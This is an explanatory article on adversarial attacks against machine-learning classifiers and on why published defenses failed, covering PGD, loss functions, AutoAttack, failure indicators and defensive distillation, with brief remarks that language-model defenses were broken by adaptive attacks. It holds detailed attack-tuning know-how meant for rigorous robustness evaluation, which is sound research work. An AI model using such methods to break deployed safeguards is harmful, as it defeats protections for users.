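# Evaluating defenses against adversarial attacks, and why so many have failed

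## Robustness claims, threat models and attack budgets

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to make it fail by choosing its input. The attacker may alter a photograph so that an image classifier mistakes a cat for a truck, modify malware until a scanner fails to detect it, or phrase a request so that a chatbot gives instructions its developers wanted it to refuse. A defense is a change meant to keep the system correct or safe under such attacks. Examples include extra training, an input filter, a detector that runs alongside the model, and randomness in the model's computation.

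Researchers have published many defenses since 2013, and most of those that experts later attacked in earnest turned out to be far weaker than reported. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference and broke six completely and a seventh partially. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses for language models. Most of these had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The original tests were usually too weak, and explaining why it is so easy to run a weak test by accident requires some vocabulary.

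### How a small change flips a label

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input. From these it computes one score per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit.

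The loss measures how badly the model does on an input with a known label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label, so it is near zero when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The gradient gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight or pixel changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

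Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They named the results adversarial examples and compared them with random noise. A classifier still labeled about half of the handwritten digits correctly under noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but it labeled none correctly after tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as strong. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, aimed a related gradient attack at security software and evaluated it according to how much the attacker knows and can alter.

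*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a perturbation's direction matters so much more than its size. An example with three inputs is enough to follow the argument.

Consider a classifier with three inputs and weights (2, −1, 3). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose a correctly classified "yes" example has a total of 0.4, which is its margin, and the attacker may move each input by at most 0.1. To lower the total most, the attacker moves every input by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so the first and third go down and the second goes up. The total changes by −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.6 and lands at −0.2, so the label flips. If the limit is 0.05, the same attack lowers the total by only 0.3, to 0.1. No other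 attack within that limit lowers it further, so the label is safe.

In general, the largest possible shift is the per-input limit, ε (epsilon), times the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 6ε, so the label can flip only once ε reaches 0.4/6, about 0.067. Someone trying random directions would probably miss the flip, because only one of the eight ways to move all three inputs by the full 0.1 flips the label. Another leaves the total at exactly zero.

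The gap between coordinated and random changes grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and a limit of 0.03 on the change to each input, a coordinated change shifts the total by about 9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.17. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.25.

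Neural networks are not linear, so the slopes change as the picture moves, and one big step in the initial direction can miss. The standard attack takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes at each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common reference:

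$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The original picture is x, the picture after t steps is xᵗ, the true label is y and the model's weights are θ. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the picture at the current step. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and α is the step size. 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes, and the projection Π replaces any picture outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, projection is the same as clipping, which moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the edge of its allowed range. The attacker also clips pixels to valid values, since a picture file can't hold a brightness below zero. The procedure is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it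 descends on the negative of the loss.

In the three-input example, with steps of 0.04 and a limit of 0.1, the total goes from 0.4 to 0.16 and then to −0.08. A third step would move each input 0.12 from its original value, so projection brings the change back to 0.1. The total ends at −0.2, the lowest the attacker can reach within the limit. On a network, the search is not guaranteed to find the worst case. The attacker usually runs it from several random points inside the permitted set, and the choice of loss and step size affects how close it comes.

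### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats it as part of the defense. This makes sense because the same classifier can be secure against one attacker but vulnerable to another.

An attacker's goal can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker must obtain one particular wrong label, which is harder. A defender therefore claims more by resisting untargeted attacks, and an attacker shows more by succeeding with targeted ones. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because it has many closely related classes, and getting a German shepherd labeled as a Doberman is hardly a meaningful break. Some attackers need only one kind of error, such as a malware author who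 wants malicious programs to be classified as harmless and has no use for the reverse.

**Permitted change.** For images, the permitted change is usually defined by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a limit ε on that norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. An image typically stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 of those steps. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once. This is the most common budget for that dataset, but papers write it on different scales. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write it as 8, while Athalye and colleagues write 0.031. Anyone comparing two papers has to check the scale first.

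The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 limit caps the overall size of the change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. On a scale from 0 to 1, an l2 limit of 1 lets the attacker change one color value from zero to full brightness if the rest of the picture stays the same, which an l-infinity limit of 8/255 rules out. In the linear example, the l2 attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight, so the third input changes the most, and needs a distance of 0.4/√14, about 0.107, to reach the boundary.

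The l2 size of a change is at most √d times its l-infinity size, where d is the number of values in the input. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this standard inequality to carry results from one norm to the other, and it also allows a rough conversion between attack budgets. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55, so moving every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74. A defense that resisted every l2 change up to 1.74 would therefore cover the whole l-infinity budget of 8/255. One that resists l2 changes only up to 0.5 covers a small part of that budget, so results for the two budgets should not share a table column.

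**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker has access to the weights and the defense. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and Nasr and colleagues separate those who see the model's scores from those who see only its final answer. "Gray-box" covers everything in between, but authors use the term so loosely that Athalye and colleagues preferred to list each item separately: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, random choices made at test time, and query access.

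Evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, even if other things stay secret. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. A design is hard to keep secret and, unlike a key, very hard to replace once it has leaked. Carlini and colleagues accordingly let a defender keep a secret if the defender can easily generate a new one and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for every input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

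Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defense is also useful in practice, because a defense that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, while success against a weak attacker doesn't show that a defense would withstand a stronger one. An adaptive attack uses this knowledge to target the particular defense, and a test without one provides little evidence of robustness.

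**Queries and computation.** A limit on queries can be realistic, since whoever runs a service can count requests and block accounts. A limit on computation is much harder to justify. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust than another merely because attacking it takes ten seconds per example instead of one. Nasr and colleagues allow that real security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography. But breaking cryptography needs more computation than current technology can provide, while a day on a cluster of graphics processors is within reach. Testers should still report how much computation they used, because it shows how hard they tried to break the defense, but a claim of robustness should not assume that attackers will use no more.

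### From a slogan to a testable claim

Carlini and colleagues describe robustness claims without a threat model as either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. The claim "Our method makes image classifiers robust to adversarial attacks" can be either. Taken literally, it is false if a critic pastes a picture of a dog over a picture of a cat and the classifier answers "dog", though nobody learns anything from this. If the critic instead finds subtle changes that fool the classifier, the defender can reply that the changes were a little too large, or that the critic should not have had the model's weights.

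Here is the same claim in a form that somebody could refute, with invented numbers:

> The released model correctly classifies 85% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and at least 60% under attack. The attacker has the weights and the code, may change each color value by up to 8/255, and has no limit on computation. An attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label.

Now 4,001 misclassified pictures, each within 8/255 of its original, are enough to refute the claim, and pictures that the model gets wrong without any change count towards the total. Critics must also keep to the stated limits. If a defense is claimed to resist l2 changes up to 1.5, finding small l-infinity changes that defeat it but exceed that l2 limit is useful research, but Carlini and colleagues insist that it is not a break, because the claim doesn't cover those changes. The claim should also include the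 accuracy without an attack, because some defenses gain robustness but get more ordinary inputs wrong.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting robust accuracy against ε, the size of the permitted change, because the customary figure, robust accuracy at a single ε, is only one point on that curve. Two models with 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 could differ considerably at 4/255 or 12/255.

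### Why an attack gives an upper bound

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy exactly, as the fraction of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. Confirming that no such change exists would mean searching every image within the attack budget, and there are far too many.

A tester runs attacks instead. If an attack finds a change that works, the picture is not robust. If every attack fails, the picture may be robust or the attacks may have been poor, but the tester records it as robust either way. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can lower it but never raise it. In the linear example, a careless tester might move only the first input, see the total fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and record "robust at 0.1" from this incomplete search.

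In ordinary testing, by contrast, a few thousand random samples give an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. But random sampling is almost useless for finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

Uesato and colleagues called the gap between a model's true and measured risk its "obscurity" to a given attack, and showed how large it can get. PixelDefend, which cleans a picture before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack used in its original paper, but less than 10% under a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget of 8/255. The accuracy of a denoising defense for ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. The model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples stayed at about 47%. Before the stronger attack,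 no one could have told from the scores which defense would hold, and if anything the two that later failed looked better.

A proof can establish a lower bound on robust accuracy. In the linear example, the arithmetic proves that no change of up to 0.05 can flip the label, whatever attack is used. A certified defense offers such a proof for a network, and the lower bound is the share of pictures that are both correctly classified and covered by a proof. If that share is 40% of the test pictures, and 60% are still classified correctly under the best attack, robust accuracy on the test set is between 40% and 60%. Each proof covers only the picture it was computed for, so a new picture needs a new proof.

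### Does anyone really attack this way?

These precise claims assume that the attacker stays within a small norm ball around a test picture. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would be restricted in this way. They found well over fifty papers with the same rules: the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Many of those papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed picture to be indistinguishable from the original.

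Their counterexamples are hard to shake off. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with it. Malware authors rewrite their programs however they like, provided the result still runs. In place of the single rule, the group sorted attackers by what they must preserve:

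| The attacker's input must | Example |
|---|---|
| look identical to a given original | no compelling case found |
| keep the content of a given original | the pirated boxing match |
| look to a person like a real input | a disguise that passes human guards |
| carry some payload, from any starting point | spam, malware |
| meet no condition at all | unlocking a stolen phone |

They also had technical objections. Norms are a poor stand-in for human vision, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but, for most pictures, is a large change in any of these norms. Some defenses also raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes them more vulnerable to an attacker who simply submits unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. To show how narrow a norm-bounded success can be, the group took the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had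 then broken under its own threat model, and changed only the background pixels, by any amount. The digits stayed legible, and accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, drawing a line at a random angle across the digit, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

Carlini and colleagues replied the following year, and Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers. They conceded that the norm-bounded attacker is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. But they called the problem a useful exercise, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that resistance to attacks within the norm ball is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

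That reply is very good when the attacker can edit the file directly. An attacker allowed to make any change that keeps the content may also make a tiny one, so the small ball lies inside the larger set of options, and a defense that fails in the ball also fails against the larger set. The argument is weaker when the attacker works with paint and stickers in front of a camera and may have no way to produce the exact pixel values that PGD found. It is also weaker when the attacker has no access to the weights and only a few queries. Gilmer and colleagues mention a social media site that might ban an uploader at the first attempt. With those exceptions, the norm ball remains valid as a minimum test, but the critics were right that a good score inside it is weak evidence that a deployed system is secure.

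In the 2018 paper, Goodfellow partly disagreed with his co-authors about whether the defense is worth using. He argued that the designer should estimate how often an attacker will be present and weigh errors on attacked and ordinary inputs accordingly. A plot in the paper shows this comparison for one defended model, which beats the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from attackers.

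Rando and colleagues describe even this minimum test, a "toy" problem, as still largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they think language models have made matters worse because attacks are no longer confined to a ball around an original input. An attack on a picture of a cat is interesting only if the result still looks like a cat, so it makes sense to limit the change. But a chatbot should never produce instructions for a weapon, whatever the user types, so any text is a legitimate attack and there is no original to stay close to. Testers then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. The measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve on the same tasks. Without an ε, the claim depends on the rest of the threat model, including who may write which part of the input, how many attempts they get and what counts as success.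 *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or goals, since a 5% rate against one kind of attacker and a 5% rate against another may represent quite different risks.

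## Running a gradient attack at full strength

A failed attack counts as a success for the defense, so poor PGD settings tend to raise the measured robust accuracy. The tester has to choose a loss, a step size, a number of steps, a number of random starts, a target and a rule for which image to keep. Attack libraries have defaults for all of these, but settings that work on one model can fail badly on another. Most failures show up in the loss curve, which plots loss against step number.

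### The loss

To turn logits into probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ its probability and y the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When a model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every coefficient is tiny. l-infinity PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can corrupt the sign.

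Suppose a model with two classes produces logits of 120 for the true class and 0 for the wrong one. The wrong class's probability is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores that probability as 0 and the true class's as exactly 1. Both coefficients in the gradient are then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The loss stays at zero, and the tester records the image as robust.

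Dividing both logits by 100 leaves the predicted label the same, because 1.2 is still larger than 0, but raises the wrong class's probability to 0.23. The gradient becomes roughly 0.0023 times the difference between the two original logits' gradients. Taking the sign removes the small factor, and the attack has a direction again.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the exponential becomes zero at a logit gap of 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. But according to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), standard 32-bit implementations already round the gradient on the true class's logit to zero at a gap of about 16.6. Beyond that point, the attack still pushes the wrong classes' logits up but no longer pushes the true class's logit down.

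Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defense whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. A cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while an attack using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits lowered it to 41.16%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that shrinking the logits helped to break defensive distillation.

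The margin loss avoids the softmax altogether. It comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

$$\mathrm{Margin}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

In the example it equals −120, and its gradient is the plain difference between the two logits' gradients, with no vanishing factor in front.

Another advantage of the margin loss is that it is above zero exactly when the model is wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't quite consistent. A ten-class model that gives the true class 13% and every other class just under 10% is still right, with a loss of about 2.0, while a model that gives the true class 45% and one rival 55% is wrong, with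 a loss of only 0.8.

An extreme rescaling of the logits could still defeat the margin loss, so Croce and Hein divided it by another difference of logits. The result is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Margin}(x,y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator of the DLR loss is the largest logit minus the third-largest. With logits of 120, 0 and −30, the loss is −120/150, or −0.8. Dividing all three logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, at −1.2/1.5. In tests on 43 models, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points weaker than DLR and at most 5 points stronger.

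DLR can also overestimate robustness. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, attacked a defense that gives all classes nearly equal scores on unfamiliar inputs, which makes DLR's denominator tiny. The defense kept 20% robust accuracy against DLR but only 2% against plain cross-entropy. No single loss is reliable for every model, so a careful tester runs at least two.

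### Steps, starts and targets

If the steps are too few or too small, the attack ends before it reaches an adversarial example. In the three-input example of the previous section, the label changes after two steps of 0.04 but not after one. The loss curve of a run that ends too early is still climbing at the last step. Steps that are too large make the curve zigzag, because the attack keeps jumping over points where the loss is high.

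A flat loss curve doesn't prove that an attack has succeeded either. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes and found that the loss usually leveled off after a few steps, at a lower value than a better step-size schedule reached. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

Random starts matter most when the loss surface is bumpy, because each run climbs whichever hill it starts on. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example for a given picture, a single run will miss it 99.9% of the time, but the chance that 10,000 runs all miss it is about 0.005%. A wide spread in final loss across runs is a sign of a bumpy surface. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single pictures and found some pictures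 where only a good starting point led to a high loss.

Targeted attacks are useful even when a defense's claim covers any wrong label. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is closest at the moment and can get stuck. A tester can instead target each of the most likely wrong classes in turn and count any misclassification as a success. Croce and Hein compared the two approaches using DLR on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), and ImageNet (a large photo collection with 1,000 classes). The targeted version was stronger on 35 of them, by up to 12.5 points. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the untargeted version was usually better.

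The last choice, which picture to return, matters because an attack goes through many pictures and succeeds if any of them fools the model. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries of the time returned the final picture, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. When they repeated the original test of a defense based on random image transformations, the attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 33% of the pictures. Keeping the picture with the highest cross-entropy is not a complete fix, because a misclassified picture can have a lower cross-entropy than a correctly classified one.

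### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) extended adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' method of training a model on PGD examples. They added a penalty for differences between the logits of an image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, against targeted attacks with perturbations limited to 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training alone.

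They had tried a suite of attacks, but none used more than ten steps or a step larger than 2/255. Ten steps of that size add up to 20/255, which is just enough to move the original image to the edge of the permitted range, with little left for changes of direction.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, took the released code and raised the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100, which reduced accuracy significantly. Under their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of pictures correctly and gave 98.6% the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. For one picture they plotted, the loss rose more slowly than on an undefended model, but the attack still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their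 published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

Mosbach and colleagues measured the effects of longer runs and more random starts separately. They tested another released model for the reduced dataset Tiny ImageNet. They also trained their own models with logit squeezing, a method from the same paper that penalizes large logits and takes less computation. The long runs used 200 steps on MNIST and 400 on the other two datasets, with larger steps than the default. The last column adds random starts, 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets.

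| Dataset and defense | Default PGD | Longer run, one start | Longer run, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

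On Tiny ImageNet, the weak test ranked the two defenses in the wrong order. The logit-pairing model led by six points under default PGD but trailed by almost thirteen under the strongest attack.

Logit pairing produced small gains in some tests. On MNIST, a model trained with it and without ordinary adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, slightly more than an adversarially trained model. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains reflected real robustness or only a loss surface that was harder for gradient attacks to optimize over.

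Careful researchers can run weak tests too. Goodfellow, who had helped found the field, and his co-authors overestimated the defense even though they used the attack that everyone recommended.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would have no settings to get wrong. It runs four attacks with fixed parameters, including two versions of APGD, their improved form of PGD.

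APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and cuts it only when progress stalls. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path. In a run of 100 steps the algorithm checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
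- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

For example, at least 15 of the 19 steps between steps 22 and 41 must raise the loss, or the first condition halves the step size. After each halving, APGD goes back to the best picture found so far. The large early steps explore the permitted range, and the smaller later ones refine that picture.

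The four attacks are:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy**, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. **APGD with a targeted form of DLR**, for 100 steps against each of the nine likeliest wrong classes. The numerator becomes the target's logit minus the true one, and the denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in place of the third.
3. **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. It approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class by a flat surface and moves towards it, again for nine targets. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is within ε.
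4. **Square Attack**, which makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so it still works when gradients are useless.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 defense shows why this is useful. It classified 79.28% of unmodified pictures correctly, and FAB didn't lower that accuracy at all. The two APGD attacks lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, because the APGD attacks succeeded on some pictures where Square Attack failed. The original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

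Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models and nine randomized cases from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was larger than 10 points for 13 models and larger than 30 for eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one model that did not drop, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Robust accuracy also fell in all nine randomized cases, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The sample leaves out defenses whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model.

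Sound defenses lost much less accuracy. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. One MNIST model was proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and scored 93.96% against AutoAttack, so no attack could have lowered its score by more than another 0.64 points.

The experiments also suggest that a tester with time to fix only one thing would gain more by changing the loss than the step-size rule. Across the 43 models trained against l-infinity attacks, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD lowered this to 54.00%, and switching the loss to DLR as well lowered it to 48.53%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not call it the ultimate attack.

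### Detecting a failed attack

AutoAttack can fail without anybody noticing. Pintor and colleagues designed six automatic checks for gradient attacks, which they call indicators of attack failure:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Use the logits, or a smooth stand-in for the faulty step |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture | Average over random draws |
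| Silent success | An earlier picture fooled the model and the last one did not | Return the best picture |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps made at least 1% of the run's total progress | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The picture fools a simplified model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

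To check for incomplete optimization, the tester first replaces the loss at each step with the best value so far, so that fluctuations don't hide the trend.

"Indicators of Attack Failure" repeated flawed evaluations of published defenses on 100 images each and fixed the problems its indicators flagged in the attacks. One ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 48% with the 10 steps of PGD its designers had used to zero with 100 steps. A detector-based defense fell from 77% to 1%. The indicators flagged no problems in the attacks on an undefended model, which had 0% accuracy, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

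Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six more recent models, most of them from the public leaderboard RobustBench. On every model, the attack failed on some pictures even with no limit on how much it could change them. Adversarial examples must exist in that case, because the attacker could in principle replace the whole picture. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which is a fair warning about the search, but they did not show that any of the six scores was too high.

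*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) suggests that such errors are usually small for l-infinity attacks on models of this sort. Its ensembles consist of minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest successful change to each picture, so one run gives robust accuracy at every ε. The paper "takes the best result for each picture from a pool of such attacks as the reference and scores ensembles by how close they come to it, with 100% as a perfect match. On 13 defenses that were not used to choose the ensembles, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% for l-infinity changes. An ensemble limited to 12,000 passes through the model scored between 99.1% and 99.9% and matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13. For l2 changes the gap was wider, with AutoAttack as low as 93.7% on one model. The comparison somewhat favors the new ensembles, because the reference comes from the same pool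 of attacks as they do.

In that l-infinity ensemble, no single run uses more than 1,000 passes, or 500 steps, and 8,700 of the 12,000 passes go to random restarts. Once a run is reasonably long, new starting points seem to help more than extra steps.

A well-behaved loss curve shows that the attack has settled, but testers can't use it to rank defenses. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, one with adversarial examples up to ε = 0.1 and the other up to 0.2. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, their average loss curves ended close together, at 0.388 and 0.440, and their robust accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At ε = 0.2, the accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a curve recorded at one ε is a poor guide to robustness at another. Durgule found that the step at which each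 picture was first misclassified separated the two models more clearly.

### A convergence checklist

Pintor and colleagues warn that an attack which triggers no indicator may still be beatable by a better one. With that caveat, a tester can check these points before reporting a number:

1. Measure the gradient at the first step. If it is zero, divide the logits by a constant or switch to the margin loss.
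2. Run cross-entropy and at least one loss based directly on the logits.
3. Try several step sizes, from about ε/10 to 2ε, or use APGD.
4. Plot the best loss so far, and run longer if the last ten steps still add 1% or more of the total progress.
5. Double the number of steps, then the number of random starts, until robust accuracy stops falling.
6. Aim at each of the likeliest wrong classes as well as running untargeted.
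7. Count a picture as broken if any step of any run fooled the model.
8. Remove the limit on the change. If accuracy does not fall to zero, the attack is at fault.

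## Recognizing masked gradients and attacking despite them

A defense masks its gradients when following them no longer leads to adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. Good attack settings do not help in this case. The classifier is about as vulnerable as before, but adversarial examples are harder to find.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the defense that first made the problem clear. It uses a softmax with a temperature, a constant that divides every logit before the softmax is applied. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a temperature of, say, 100 and records the probabilities it gives each training picture, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. The defender then trains a second network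 of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature 100, and runs it at temperature 1 after training.

On one network, attack success fell from 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰.

The gradient shrinks because the softmax temperature drops from 100 to 1 after training. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large at temperature 1. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the ten logits and found an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. With logits that large, the cross-entropy gradient usually rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

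An attack that works on the logits avoids the rounding, but the one Papernot had designed failed for another reason. It tries to change as few pixels as possible, and it treats every change in a logit as equally important. It may therefore reject a pixel that strongly favors the target class because the same pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class from −40 to −20, which makes no difference to the output. Larger logits make this mistake more common. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again, took the gradient after the softmax, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The old attack had succeeded on 0.45% of digits at temperature 100. The new one produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4%, changing 36 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. On an undistilled network it succeeded 86% of the time. They acknowledged that the comparison was not quite fair because they had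 tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the result still suggests that distillation gives little if any protection.

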